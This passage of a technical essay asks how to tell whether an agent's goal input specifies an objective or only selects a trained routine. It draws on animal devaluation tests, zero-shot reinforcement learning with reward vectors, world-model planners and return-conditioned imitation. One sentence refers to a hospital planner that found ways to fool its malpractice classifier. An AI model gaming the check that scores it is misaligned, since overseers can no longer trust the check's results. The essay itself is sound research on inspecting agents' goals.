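Suppose that after someone moves the cup, a robot with the cup as its objective would succeed 90% of the time and a selector 5% of the time, by luck. One success multiplies the odds in favor of an objective by 0.90/0.05 = 18, so someone who had thought a selector ten times as likely would now think an objective nearly twice as likely. One failure multiplies those odds by 0.10/0.95, which favors a selector by 9.5 to 1.

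A second success in the same rearranged kitchen would count for less than another factor of 18, because the same accident might explain both. For example, the robot's usual path might run past the table where the cup now stands. Putting the cup somewhere else each time is better.

The factor also depends on the kind of selector. A robot might have one flexible routine for each object, such as "drive down the hallway, look for the red cup and grasp it". If the cup were moved, this routine would do nearly as well as an objective specification, so success would barely change the odds between them. To tell them apart, the tester would have to block the hallway.

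### Making the outcome worthless

Psychologists have worked on a similar problem for decades. A hungry rat that presses a lever for food may be pressing to get the food, or simply because the sight of the lever now triggers pressing. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes the standard test, outcome devaluation, which Adams and Dickinson developed.

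The experimenters first train the rat to press the lever for food pellets. Then, away from the lever, they make the pellets unattractive by letting the rat eat its fill or by pairing the pellets with an injection that causes nausea. Finally, they return the rat to the lever and count its presses, without delivering any pellets. A control group can receive the same pellets and injections on separate days, so that illness alone cannot explain a difference in pressing.

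A rat will press less only if it knows that pressing produces pellets and takes into account what pellets are worth to it now. If it presses as much as before, the experimenters call the behavior a habit. They withhold the pellets because a rat that received one could learn from that to stop pressing, and the test is supposed to measure what the rat can work out beforehand.

Rats usually pass this test after moderate training and fail it after long training. Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, found the same in 27 mice that pressed a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink. After initial training, one group spent two days and the other seven on a schedule in which a press earned a drink only after a wait that averaged 30 seconds. The mice were tested twice, once after drinking as much as they wanted of the flavor they had been earning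 and once after doing the same with the other flavor. The two-day mice pressed much less after filling up on the flavor they had been earning, while the seven-day mice pressed about equally in both tests.

In a further test, drinks came automatically every 20 seconds, and any press restarted the wait. Mice could get the most drinks by not pressing, but the seven-day mice pressed more than the two-day mice and got fewer drinks. When the researchers inhibited the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region involved in habits, mice with long training became sensitive to both changes again. They seem to have kept the ability to act for a goal without using it.

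The amount of training does not show whether a behavior is habitual or goal-directed. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) reviews experiments in which rats that could press freely for long sessions formed a habit after about 360 rewarded presses. When pressing earned food only during a 30-second tone, rats were still goal-directed after about 1,054 rewarded presses. In those experiments, pressing earned food during only half of the tones. When the experimenters let rats earn food during every tone and kept the total number of rewards the same, the rats formed a habit.

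Bouton suggests that animals stop attending to what they are doing once the reward is predictable. This resembles how a lookup fits the training data when an instruction always goes with the same movement, although the cause may be quite different. But when the signal was the lever sliding into the box, rats formed habits whether or not the reward was predictable.

Habits also develop faster when food becomes available after a certain time than when it comes after a certain number of presses. *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* reports that rats given alcohol after a certain number of presses still responded to devaluation, as a group, after at least 100 sessions. Bouton reports that moving an animal to a different box or giving it an unexpected reward can restore goal-directed behavior after a habit has formed.

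### When goal-directed behavior looks like habit

Attempts to produce habits in people show how the test can go wrong. De Wit and colleagues tried five times to induce habits through long training and failed each time. Other researchers also found no effect of longer training, but many of their participants kept working for devalued snacks even after a single day of training. These researchers concluded that the task must create habits very quickly.

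Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that the snacks had never lost their value, because someone who has just eaten a lot of chocolate may still want to win more to take home. They used money instead. Participants pressed keys to earn pictures of diamonds and gold bars, which were worth the same amount, and were then told that earning one of the two would now cost them money.

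Of 107 participants, 71 clearly changed their behavior, and most of the other 36 changed it somewhat. Clear change was more common after longer training (40 of 52 people) than after brief training (31 of 55), which is the opposite of what we would expect if training formed habits. The people who changed least also tended to rate the devalued picture as more pleasant than the others did. Some of them had probably misunderstood the announcement and were sensibly pursuing something they still believed was valuable.

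The correlation between how well devaluation had worked and how much behavior changed was only 0.32, so misunderstanding does not explain everything. But it is a good reason to check each participant, because the average can look fine even when devaluation fails for a third of the group. Switching to a different test may not help either. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) studied a test in which responding prevents the reward, as it did for the mice, and reported that it did not detect habits induced in people.

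### Why devaluation alone is not enough

An agent can respond perfectly to a change in what outcomes are worth and still fail when its actions stop working as they used to. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, discuss an agent of this kind. It stores a table M(s, s′), called the successor representation, which records how often it expects to visit each state s′ after starting from s, with later visits counting for less. It then computes the value of being in s by combining this table with the current rewards R:

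V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′), summed over all states s′.

Suppose an animal can turn left toward cheese or right toward an apple, and its table gives 0.9 expected visits to the cheese after a left turn and 0.9 to the apple after a right turn. If cheese is worth 1 and the apple 0.5, left is worth 0.9 and right 0.45, so the animal goes left. If the cheese then makes it ill and the value of cheese drops to 0, left is worth 0, so the animal immediately goes right and passes the devaluation test.

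But suppose the cheese is fine and someone blocks the left corridor. The table still lists 0.9 visits to the cheese after a left turn, so the animal goes left and finds a wall. The table changes only after the animal experiences the new layout. An agent with a model of the maze can update the one entry for that corridor and plan again. An agent that has stored only the value of each action needs new experience whether the cheese or the maze changes.

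Mugan, Amemiya and colleagues (2023), in *Navigation through the complex world*, list three classic ways to separate habit from planning: devaluing an outcome, changing how likely an action is to earn a reward, and changing what an action leads to. They also say these tests may not separate the two if an animal plans over ready-made chunks of movement, because it would behave much like one that triggers the same chunks by habit. The difference would be whether the animal's brain represents the goal or the current situation when it chooses.

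### A proposal for language-model agents

In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) proposed a devaluation test for AI agents built on language models. They are interested in psychiatry, where researchers disagree about why people with obsessive-compulsive disorder more often keep responding for outcomes they have been told are worthless. One explanation is weak knowledge of what each action achieves, and the other is overly strong habits.

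In the proposed experiment, an agent earns rewards for its responses to various cues. One copy gets brief training and an identical copy gets long training. The experimenters then make an outcome worthless, either by telling the agent or by silently ceasing to reward that outcome in a separate phase. Afterwards they test the agent without feedback. The agent should not be able to make its usual response in the separate phase. If it could, and earned nothing, training would weaken the response directly, and the experimenters would learn little from the later test. Experiments with rats avoid this problem by making the rats sick from the pellets while the lever is out of reach.

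Schulz and Scheuber expect an agent with weak knowledge of outcomes to ignore devaluation after both brief and long training, and to do badly when asked which outcome each response earns. An agent with strong habits should ignore devaluation only after long training, and should still know which outcome each response earns. Silencing its internal pathway from cue to response should restore its sensitivity to devaluation, as inhibiting the striatum did in the mice.

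These predictions are useful beyond psychiatry because the devaluation test alone cannot distinguish an agent with strong habits from one with weak knowledge. An agent with strong habits is close to a selector, because a cue triggers a response whatever its outcome is now worth. An agent with weak knowledge may be trying to achieve the outcome but lack the information to do so.

Language models are also harder to test because they have read a great deal about habits. An agent might keep responding for a worthless outcome because that is what usually happens in the accounts it has read. Schulz and Scheuber therefore add a "told copy", which is given a description of the training history but no training. If it shows the same pattern, the experiment cannot distinguish an effect of training from an effect of reading about it. They also warn that tasks this simple can be solved in many ways, so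 behavior alone reveals little about how an agent solves them. The silencing test is more informative, but it requires habit and goal-directed components that researchers can tell apart, which current networks rarely have. Schulz and Scheuber had not run the experiment when they proposed it.

### Four tests for a goal input

The devaluation test changes what an outcome is worth. For an agent with a goal input, a tester can also change the goal, the scene, or what an action leads to. The table applies each change to the household robot.

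| Test | What the tester does | If the input is a selector | If it specifies an objective | How lack of skill could look like a selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained goal | Asks for a green bowl that appeared in no demonstration | Runs the routine for the nearest trained instruction and may bring the red cup | Brings the bowl | The robot cannot recognize the bowl or grip its rim |
| Moved target | Puts the red cup on the table and the blue mug on the shelf | Goes to the shelf and brings the mug | Takes the cup from the table | The robot cannot see the cup, or its arm does not reach |
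| Blocked route | Puts a clothes rack in the hallway | Keeps trying the hallway, or stops | Goes through the dining room or moves the rack | The robot does not know that the dining room connects |
| Outcome made worthless | Asks it to lay the table for tea, then says that Anna, who uses the red cup, isn't coming | Fetches the red cup anyway | Leaves the cup on the shelf | The robot does not understand the message, or does not know whose cup it is |

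The last test needs a goal for which the cup is only a means. If the instruction were "fetch the red cup", a robot with that objective should fetch it whether or not anyone wanted tea, so it would be wrong to call this a habit.

None of the four tests is decisive alone. A robot with a routine for finding any named object might pass the first two but fail the third. One that works like the successor representation could pass the fourth but fail the third. Passing all four is harder to explain without an objective, especially if the tester combines them by asking for the green bowl while the hallway is blocked.

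Scoring the robot's first choice also helps. A robot that drives into the rack, backs off and eventually wanders through the dining room could have reached the cup by trial and error alone. One that turns toward the dining room as soon as it sees the rack has probably predicted what would happen if it kept going. Experimenters withhold food from the rat for the same reason.

### Telling a selector from a clumsy agent

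A robot could fail any of these tests because it isn't pursuing the goal or because it is pursuing it badly. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* makes this point about its own agents and tests their basic capabilities first. Schulz and Scheuber draw a similar distinction between a machine's abilities, which are what it can do when the situation calls for it, and its dispositions, which are what it does when its abilities are intact. A failure is good evidence that the goal input is a selector only if the robot has the abilities the test requires.

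We can learn a lot from a clumsy agent's successes but very little from its failures. Suppose, in the earlier arithmetic, that a clumsy robot with the cup as its objective would succeed only 30% of the time after the cup moves. A failure then multiplies the odds that the cup is its objective by 0.70/0.95, or about 0.74, which is hardly any evidence against it. A success still multiplies those odds by 0.30/0.05 = 6.

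Testers should first make sure that the task is possible and that the new goal reaches the agent. Chen and colleagues found that the new goal did not always reach the robot in LIBERO-PRO, a set of simulated robot tests. For tests with a changed instruction, the released code took the instruction from a file name that still contained the old wording. The program gave the robot the old instruction but scored it on the new one, so a robot that followed its instruction correctly would have failed.

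After correcting this, they wrote a simple program that read the target object from the instruction and picked it up using exact positions from the simulator. It succeeded in 90 of 100 trials on a set of tasks where π0.5's success rate was 11%. This shows that the instructions arrived and the tasks were feasible, but not that π0.5 could have done them, since π0.5 has to find the objects through a camera.

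A tester can check the robot's skill by asking for the same movement under a different goal. Suppose the robot learned to take the blue mug from the table and the red cup from the shelf, but leaves the red cup when asked to take it from the table. The tester can put the mug in the same spot and ask for that instead. If the robot picks up the mug, it can see the table, reach it and grip something of about that size. Poor skill is then an unlikely explanation for leaving the cup, provided the robot can also recognize the cup away from its shelf.

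The way a robot fails is also informative. If it drives to the table, reaches for the red cup and knocks it over, it was probably trying to get the cup. If it goes smoothly to the shelf and brings back the blue mug, it is skilled but used that skill to carry out its old routine.

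## Theory of policies indexed by a reward vector

An agent can also receive its goal as a reward vector. For the best-studied agents of this kind, we can tell from the design which goals the vector specifies and for which goals it only selects a policy trained for a different goal.

These agents come from *zero-shot reinforcement learning*. The agent first learns from experience that contains no rewards. It then receives a reward function and has to act well without further practice. Researchers also call such agents *behavioral foundation models*, because a single model is meant to serve many tasks.

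### From features to a family of policies

The basic method uses *successor features*, which Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*. The agent first learns a feature map φ, which turns each state s into d numbers, φ(s). For a household robot, one number might reflect the robot's distance from the sink and another whether the robot is holding something, although learned features are usually harder to interpret.

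Any list of d numbers z then defines a reward function, which weights the features by z and adds them up:

r_z(s) = φ(s)·z = φ₁(s)z₁ + … + φ_d(s)z_d.

Next, a network learns a whole family of policies π_z, each for its own reward r_z. The training algorithm keeps drawing new vectors z and improving the policy for each. To do this it learns the successor features

ψ(s, a, z) = E[ φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … ],

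the discounted sum of features that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows π_z from then on. The value of that action for the reward r_z is simply ψ(s, a, z)·z, and π_z takes the action with the highest value. This is the successor representation of the animal choosing between cheese and an apple, with features in place of individual states.

After training, someone supplies a reward function r. A regression finds the vector that reproduces it best over the states in the data,

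z_r = the z that minimizes E[ (r(s) − φ(s)·z)² ],

and the agent runs the policy for z_r.

One weakness of this method is that φ needs a training objective of its own, and nothing guarantees that the resulting features suit the later steps. The *forward-backward* method learns everything together. It approximates how often π_z will visit a future state s′, relative to how common s′ is in the data, by a product F(s, a, z)·B(s′). The forward part F summarizes where an action leads, and the backward part B summarizes the state that the agent might reach. A new reward becomes

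z_r = E[ r(s)B(s) ],

an average of the backward vectors weighted by reward, and the value of an action is F(s, a, z_r)·z_r. If the product were exact, this would give the best policy for any bounded reward. In practice the vectors are too short for that, so the method still loses information about some rewards.

### Which goals the vector can specify

A reward is in the *span* of the features if some weighted sum of them equals it in every state. The regression then reproduces the reward exactly, and the retrieved policy is the best one for the task, as Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*. This assumes that training succeeded for the resulting vector, in which case the vector specifies an objective for these rewards. The policy pursues the goal from any state that training covered, even if the goal itself never came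 up in training.

When a reward lies outside the span of the features, the regression discards the part they cannot express. Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models*, point out that the discarded part may be crucial to the task. In the extreme case, the reward is orthogonal to every feature and the regression returns z = 0, which carries no information about the task.

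Some loss is unavoidable because a reward function on n places consists of n numbers, so if z has fewer than n, different rewards must share a vector. Ollivier (2025), in *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, proves that the best policy for a vector is the one that is optimal for the average of all the rewards that share it, weighted by how likely each is. The agent then goes straight to the place where this average is highest and stays there if it can, rather than hedging between the rewards, even if nobody asked for it to go there.

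Ollivier also analyzes the case of a single feature, in a world where the agent can go anywhere and stay there. If the rewards follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, an agent using the best possible feature compares the rewards in only two places and goes to the one with the higher reward, so even a huge reward in a third place would not change its behavior.

For rewards outside the span, the request selects one policy from the family, and that policy pursues the objective it acquired in training.

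### Two requests with the same vector

Suppose three places, A, B and C, are equally common in the data and have features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). C's features are the sum of A's and B's, so for any z, the reconstructed reward at C is the sum of the reconstructed rewards at A and B. No z can represent a reward function that lacks this property.

One user wants the agent to go only to C, so the reward is 0 at A, 0 at B and 1 at C. The regression minimizes

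z₁² + z₂² + (z₁ + z₂ − 1)².

Setting the derivatives to zero gives 2z₁ + z₂ = 1 and z₁ + 2z₂ = 1, so z = (1/3, 1/3).

Another user wants the agent to go to A or B but never to C. The regression now minimizes

(z₁ − 1)² + (z₂ − 1)² + (z₁ + z₂)²,

which leads to the same two equations and so to the same vector.

| Place | Features | Reward for "only C" | Reward for "A or B, never C" | Reconstructed reward for both |
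|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| B | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| C | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 2/3 |

The agent goes to C either way, which is what the first user wanted but the one place the second user ruled out. A less capable agent might have missed C by accident, but this one reaches it from any starting point.

Collecting more data at C would not help. As long as A and B are equally common, the two components of z stay equal and positive for both requests, so C's reconstructed reward remains twice that of A or B. Adding a third feature that is 1 at C and 0 elsewhere would solve the problem, because the agent could then express any reward on the three places, but real environments have far too many states to give each its own feature.

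### Reading the request or reading the vector

An inspector who reads the request "A or B, never C" would predict the wrong behavior. One who computes φ(s)·z for each place would find the highest value at C and predict correctly. The request describes what the user wants, and the vector describes what the selected policy learned to pursue. Either could reasonably be called "the agent's goal", so the inspector has to know which one they are reading.

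The agent can do the right thing even when the reward and its reconstruction differ, so a difference alone is not a reason for alarm. For "only C", the reconstruction is off by 1/3 in every place and the agent still behaves correctly. Tu and colleagues prove a bound that explains this. The value an agent loses by optimizing a reconstructed reward is at most the largest error in the reward multiplied by a measure of how far its visits to states differ from those of the best policy. The loss is zero if either factor is zero, so a wrong reward does no harm if it leads to the right behavior.

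The policy a reward vector selects can also fall short of the best policy for that reward, because one network has to learn the whole family of policies. Sikchi and colleagues held the trained policies fixed and searched for better vectors, using only the reconstructed reward and recorded data. If each policy were the best one for its reward, the search should not have helped. It raised performance by about 10–15% with two of the methods they tested, and they suspect imperfect training is the cause.

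### Finding a better vector for the same request

In the three-place example, the vector (−1, −1) gives reconstructed rewards of −1, −1 and −2. An agent that has to be in one of the three places would avoid C, as the second user wanted. The family contained a suitable policy, but the regression did not find it.

The same is true of much larger models. Sikchi and colleagues let agents attempt a task for a few episodes and adjusted only z, using the true reward. Within 20 episodes, one of their algorithms improved performance by about 10% on standard simulated bodies and about 40% on a simulated humanoid. It needed to restart the simulation from any state, which is not possible with a real robot.

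Tu and colleagues improve the vector without any trials. They divide the states in the data into a high-reward group and a low-reward group, start from the regression's answer, and adjust z to widen the gap between the groups' reconstructed rewards. A penalty with weight λ keeps the reconstructed rewards close to the regression's. For "A or B, never C", the quantity to minimize is

log(e^(−z₁) + e^(−z₂)) + (z₁ + z₂) + λ × penalty.

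By symmetry, both components of the best vector equal some number x. The expression then reduces to a constant plus x + 2λ(x − 1/3)², which is smallest at x = 1/3 − 1/(4λ). If λ is below 3/4, x is negative and the agent avoids C. For "only C", the same calculation gives x = 1/3 + 1/(4λ), so the agent still goes to C. Unlike the regression, the method therefore distinguishes the two requests when λ is below 3/4.

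On OGBench, a set of simulated navigation and object-handling tasks, this raised the average success rate of a forward-backward model from 40.8% to 44.8%, and of a newer model, TD-JEPA, from 32.6% to 45.3%. It also improved results on 18 of 20 tasks in a standard set of simulated bodies and on 42 of 45 humanoid tasks. The trained networks stayed the same, so some of the earlier failures came from how the request was translated into a vector rather than from a lack of skill.

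Adding features is a less reliable remedy. In one maze, with the same number of reward samples, the regression's success rate fell from 74.3% with 50 features to 9.2% with 500. Tu and colleagues' method reached 79.6% with 500 features.

A vector can work better than the regression's answer, but it will reproduce the requested reward less accurately, because the regression by definition gives the closest reconstruction. From (−1, −1), an inspector could correctly predict that the agent will avoid C, but would have trouble guessing that the user had offered a reward for reaching A or B. People who search for better vectors are using them to elicit behavior, much as engineers try different phrasings on a robot.

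### Choosing among a finite set of policies

An older approach keeps a finite set of policies, π₁ to π_n, that the agent learned for the vectors z₁ to z_n. Each has its own successor features ψ_i, so the agent can quickly compute how well each would do on a new reward. *Generalized policy improvement* uses these estimates at every step. In state s, the agent takes the action a with the highest value of

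max over i of ψ_i(s, a)·z.

With accurate estimates, the resulting policy is at least as good for the new reward as any single policy in the set. It can be better because the agent chooses again at each step. Suppose a robot has learned one policy for collecting red cups and another for collecting blue mugs. If both become equally valuable, it can repeatedly go for whichever is nearer, following a path that neither policy would have taken.

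This does more than select a trained behavior, but the agent values each action as if it would follow a single old policy from then on. It can therefore miss a plan that yields high reward only after several switches between policies.

Di Ventura and colleagues extend earlier results to bound the value that the agent loses compared with the best possible policy:

loss ≤ (2 / (1 − γ)) × ( ‖φ‖ · min_i ‖z − z_i‖ + ‖r − φ·z‖ ) + error from inaccurate ψ_i.

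The first term in the large brackets is the distance from the new vector to the nearest trained one, scaled by the size of the features. The second is the part of the reward that the features cannot express.

Suppose γ = 0.95, the features have length at most 1, and both the reconstruction and the estimates are perfect. If the nearest trained vector is 0.1 away, the agent loses at most 40 × 0.1 = 4, compared with the total of 20 it would collect by earning a reward of 1 at every step. If the nearest vector is 0.5 away, the bound rises to 20, which guarantees nothing when rewards are between 0 and 1.

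The error bound for a network that covers all vectors does not include this distance, but the distance can still increase the network's approximation error. Di Ventura and colleagues computed the errors exactly in a small four-room world with 104 positions. When they trained on only four tasks, a test task's distance from the nearest training task contributed directly to the error of the finite set. For the networks that covered all vectors, it made the approximation worse. The methods had similar total errors. A network may therefore perform poorly on a vector in the span if it never trained on similar vectors.

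### Held-out rewards

Performance can vary a lot between requests that look equally simple. Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026), in *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction Is a Strong Baseline for Behavioral Foundation Models*, used simulated tasks, such as moving a point to one corner of a maze, to test agents that had trained without rewards. Out of a maximum of 1,000, a forward-backward model averaged 944 for the top left corner and 273 for the bottom right. Their own method averaged 890 and 193 for the same corners.

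Their method trains the features by having the agent predict the next state's features. They found that prediction alone makes the features of different states increasingly similar, which shrinks the features' span and therefore the set of goals the agent can represent. A penalty that keeps the features distinct prevents this.

*Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested how well an agent that acts on a reward vector can follow rewards it didn't train on. The agent controlled a simulated two-legged walker in 10,000 variations of its body. It learned from one reward, for walking forward, and also learned without rewards, as a behavioral foundation model does. It then received new rewards, for walking backward, crouching, or walking while crouching, in new bodies. The agent inferred the vector from the rewards it received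 over successive episodes, and it kept improving long past two episodes, the length of its training trials. A comparison agent without reward-free learning failed to follow the new rewards.

The results were less encouraging on MetaWorld, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, where the agent trained on 45 tasks and failed on the five held-out ones. It did adapt to another unfamiliar reward, for reaching a hidden target position, when the targets came from places it had visited while exploring, so the new goal required only behavior it already had. A new reward vector can direct existing behavior toward a new purpose, but it apparently cannot produce a skill the agent lacks.

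New surroundings are even harder to handle. Grigsby and colleagues built a grid world where they could rearrange the colored squares. Standard models trained on one layout adapted to new rewards, but models trained on several layouts failed immediately. Such a policy has no information about which layout it is in, so it learns a compromise between them. Performance recovered when the researchers added a network that inferred the layout from the agent's recent experience.

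The successor representation had the same weakness when the corridor was blocked. If a clothes rack blocks a hallway that was always clear in training, changing z gives a household robot no information about the rack.

### Planning with a world model

A planner would handle the clothes rack differently, but the definition of zero-shot reinforcement learning excludes planning. Di Ventura and colleagues explain that planning and further training both produce policies that the learned representation does not already encode. They consider searching through the encoded policies a borderline case, because the search only selects among existing behaviors but takes longer when there are more policies.

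By this definition, every method in the field selects from what training produced. Some of their goal inputs can still specify an objective in the sense that matters to an inspector. If the family contains the best policy for every reward in the span, choosing the right member gives the same result as computing a policy on the spot. The results differ when the family has no suitable policy or the world has changed since training.

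An agent with an explicit planner has a *world model*, which predicts the next state from the current state and an action. The goal enters through a cost function, which scores predicted outcomes. At each step the agent

1. proposes many sequences of actions,
2. predicts where each sequence leads,
3. scores the predicted outcomes with the cost function, and
4. carries out the first action of the best sequence, then repeats the process from what it now observes.

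*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Jeen, 2024) presents a controller for the energy use of buildings. In outline, several neural networks predict how the building will respond, and the controller compares the predicted rewards of many action sequences. Its designers built in this planning, whereas other networks may learn to plan internally.

In the three-place example, a planner could use the reward for "A or B, never C" unchanged. It would predict that going to C earns 0 and going to A earns 1, so it would go to A. If its world model includes the clothes rack, it can also predict that the hallway route will fail and choose the dining room instead.

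Requests can still merge when an agent plans. Many world models predict features instead of full states. If the cost function can only take a weighted sum of these features, C again gets the sum of the values of A and B. A more flexible cost function avoids this because the three places have different features, so it can assign each place any value.

The most serious remaining errors are in the predictions. Jeen warns that learned simulators are only approximately correct and can be badly wrong outside their training data. Planning can make this worse, because an agent that compares many action sequences will favor those whose predicted outcomes are too favorable. The hospital planner had the same problem with its scoring when it found ways to fool its malpractice classifier.

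Jajoo and colleagues bound the loss for an agent that acts on learned predictions of features. When the prediction loss is small, the bound grows roughly as the product of four factors: the square root of the prediction loss, the largest possible reward, 1/(1 − γ)², and a measure of how poorly the data cover the relevant behavior. When γ = 0.95, the factor 1/(1 − γ)² is 400, so small prediction errors can matter a lot in long tasks. The bound also assumes that the reward is in the span of the features, so it gives no guarantee for requests like "A or B, never C".

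Gaps in the data also harm policy families. Jeen removed every leftward movement from a maze dataset and trained a forward-backward model on the rest to reach two goals. The model overestimated the value of the missing actions and reached neither goal. A variant that assigned lower values to actions absent from the data reached both.

Even a planner with a good model can search only some of the possible sequences, and only to a limited depth, so it may miss the best plan. It also relies on its estimate of the current state. If it misidentifies the blue mug as the red cup, it will fetch the mug, even though the cost function correctly specifies the cup. An inspector should therefore read the predicted outcome of the chosen plan along with the cost function. An explicit planner computes that prediction before it moves, so the inspector can check whether the object in it is the red cup.

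## Experiments with simulated agents given new goals

In a simulator, researchers can control exactly which goals an agent is trained on and then test it on others. Agents that imitate the actions that came before an outcome are the easiest to analyze, because a short derivation shows what their goal input does.

### Asking for an outcome

Researchers can train a network on recordings of many attempts at a game, each with its total reward, or *return*. The network learns to predict the recorded action from the current state and the return that the attempt went on to earn. When someone then enters a high return, the network acts as the recorded players did in attempts that ended that well. The best-known example is the Decision Transformer of 2021. The input can also be a place to reach instead of a return. In that case, researchers pick a state that the recorded player reached later and treat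 it as the goal of the earlier actions.

With unlimited data, such a network learns how likely each recorded action was, given the state and the return. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, use Bayes' rule to rewrite this as

P(a | s, R) = P(a | s) P(R | s, a) / P(R | s).

The denominator is the same for every action, so

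P(a | s, R) ∝ P(a | s) P(R | s, a).

The first factor is how often the recorded players took the action, and the second is how often the return R followed it. An agent that pursued reward would compare the average return of each action and ignore how often the players had taken each one.

Suppose a safe action always pays 5, while a gamble pays 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. The recorded players chose each half the time. A user who wants a lot of reward asks for 10. The safe action gets a weight of 0.5 × 0 = 0 and the gamble gets 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, so the agent always gambles and earns 1 on average. If the user had asked for 5, the agent would have chosen the safe action and earned 5.

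Asking for a return of 20 is no better, because no recorded action led to 20 and the formula becomes 0/0. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that nothing in training constrains what the network does when asked for a return far above any in the data.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues give an example where an agent does badly even though the user asks for exactly what they want. The gambling agent could be defended because it was asked for exactly 10 and only the gamble can yield 10, but that defense fails here. Suppose an attempt can only be won or lost. A good action wins 90% of the time, but the recorded players took it only 10% of the time. A bad action wins 10% of the time, and they took it 90% of the time. If the user asks for a win, the agent weights each action by how often the players took it times how often it wins. The weights are 0.1 × 0.9 and 0.9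 × 0.1, which are equal, so the agent picks each action half the time. It wins half its attempts, although it could win 90% of them, and no other request would have worked better.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, tested this with a choice between a sure reward of 1 and two gambles that lose on average. The recorded players chose all three equally often. One of the gambles also paid 1 when it won, so a third of the attempts that earned 1 were gambles. A network that imitates those attempts takes that gamble a third of the time. Because the gamble averages −2.5, the network averages about −0.17. More data wouldn't change this. Their best result from a return-conditioned agent was an average of −0.02, while a standard method that estimates the value of each action earned 1.0.

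They also prove that this kind of imitation can reliably achieve a requested outcome only if knowing the outcome in advance would not help anyone predict how the environment will respond to the agent's actions. Returns usually fail this condition, because a high return is partly a sign of good luck. To address this, they group similar attempts so that knowing an attempt's group gives no information about its luck, then label each attempt with its group's average return. In the earlier example, every gamble would be labeled 1 and every safe choice 5, so nobody could request 10. With these labels, performance rose from 0.80 to 0.99 in the board game Connect Four and from 0.57 to 0.81 in the puzzle game 2048, out of a maximum of 1.

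Imitating successes is a form of optimization. Russo (2026) proves in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that when attempts either succeed or fail, exactly imitating the successful ones never lowers the success rate. The gain can be tiny, however. If two actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time and the recorded players chose them equally often, imitation raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the possible gain. Russo also warns that counting every return above some threshold as a success can conflict with the true objective. In the gamble, if a return of 10 counts as success, imitation doubles the success rate from 5% to 10%, but the average payoff falls from 3 to 1.

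Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that, in a world without randomness, the agent acts optimally if someone asks for the best achievable return and the recordings include attempts that earned it. The second condition can be very hard to meet. In one of their examples, the recorded players first chose between two branches and then collected rewards for the rest of the H steps. Modest returns came more often from the worse branch, so asking for a modest return favors that branch. Only asking for a return above H/2 favors the better branch, and fewer than one attempt in 10^(H/2) earned that much, which means fewer than one in ten billion when H is 20.

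### Joining pieces of experience

Goals that are places raise a different problem. Suppose some recordings show a robot going from the sink to the hallway and others show it going from the hallway to the dining table, but none shows the whole trip. To get from the sink to the table, the robot has to join the two pieces, which is called *stitching*. An agent that plans with a map does this routinely, but an imitator has never seen a recording that starts at the sink and has the table as its goal.

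Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the Gap Between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*, turned this into a formal definition. The recordings come from several policies β_h, and imitation trains on pairs of a state and a goal that a single β_h connects. We can also construct an average policy,

β(a | s) = Σ β_h(a | s) P(h | s), summed over all h,

where P(h | s) is the probability that a recording passing through state s came from policy h. The average policy visits each state as often as the recorded policies do overall, but it can connect pairs that none of them connects. In the hallway, for example, it may switch from the policy that came from the sink to the one that goes to the table. An agent stitches well if it does about as well on the average policy's pairs as on the pairs from training. More recordings from the same policies can't supply the missing pairs, because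 those pairs have probability zero.

Many researchers expected *temporal-difference learning* to solve this problem. It updates the estimated value of an action using the estimated value of what comes next:

Q(s, a) ← r + γQ(s′, a′).

Suppose the goal is the table. The hallway first gets a high value from recordings that continue from there to the table, and the sink then gets a high value from recordings that lead from it to the hallway. The two sets of recordings only need to share the hallway. *Monte Carlo* methods instead learn from the return that followed in each attempt, so they cannot pass value from one recording to another in this way.

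Ghugare and colleagues tested two imitation methods, the Decision Transformer and a simpler network called RvS. Earlier maze benchmarks were weak evidence that such methods could stitch, because most of the start-goal pairs they tested were also in the training data. The researchers made new recordings in which each policy stayed in its own region of the maze, with a small overlap between regions. Both methods struggled when tested on trips from one region to another. Ten times more data barely helped the Decision Transformer, and extra layers made no difference.

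A toy world with five places and two moves, up and right, shows most clearly what the networks had learned. No recording went from place 1 to place 4. Ghugare and colleagues trained ten Decision Transformers that differed only in their random seed, and three of them got from place 1 to place 4. Those three had learned to move up from place 1 whatever the goal was. The other seven had learned to move right from any place when the goal was place 4. When the researchers changed the recordings so that the correct move from place 1 depended on the goal, all ten failed.

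In the seven failures, the goal input acted almost purely as a selector, since "place 4" picked the move "right". The three successes show that an agent can reach a goal it has never been paired with while ignoring the goal input. A tester can detect this only by giving the agent different goals from the same starting point.

### Is temporal-difference learning needed?

*Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that learn values from their own trial and error. The agents move boxes around a small grid and receive a picture of the desired arrangement as their goal.

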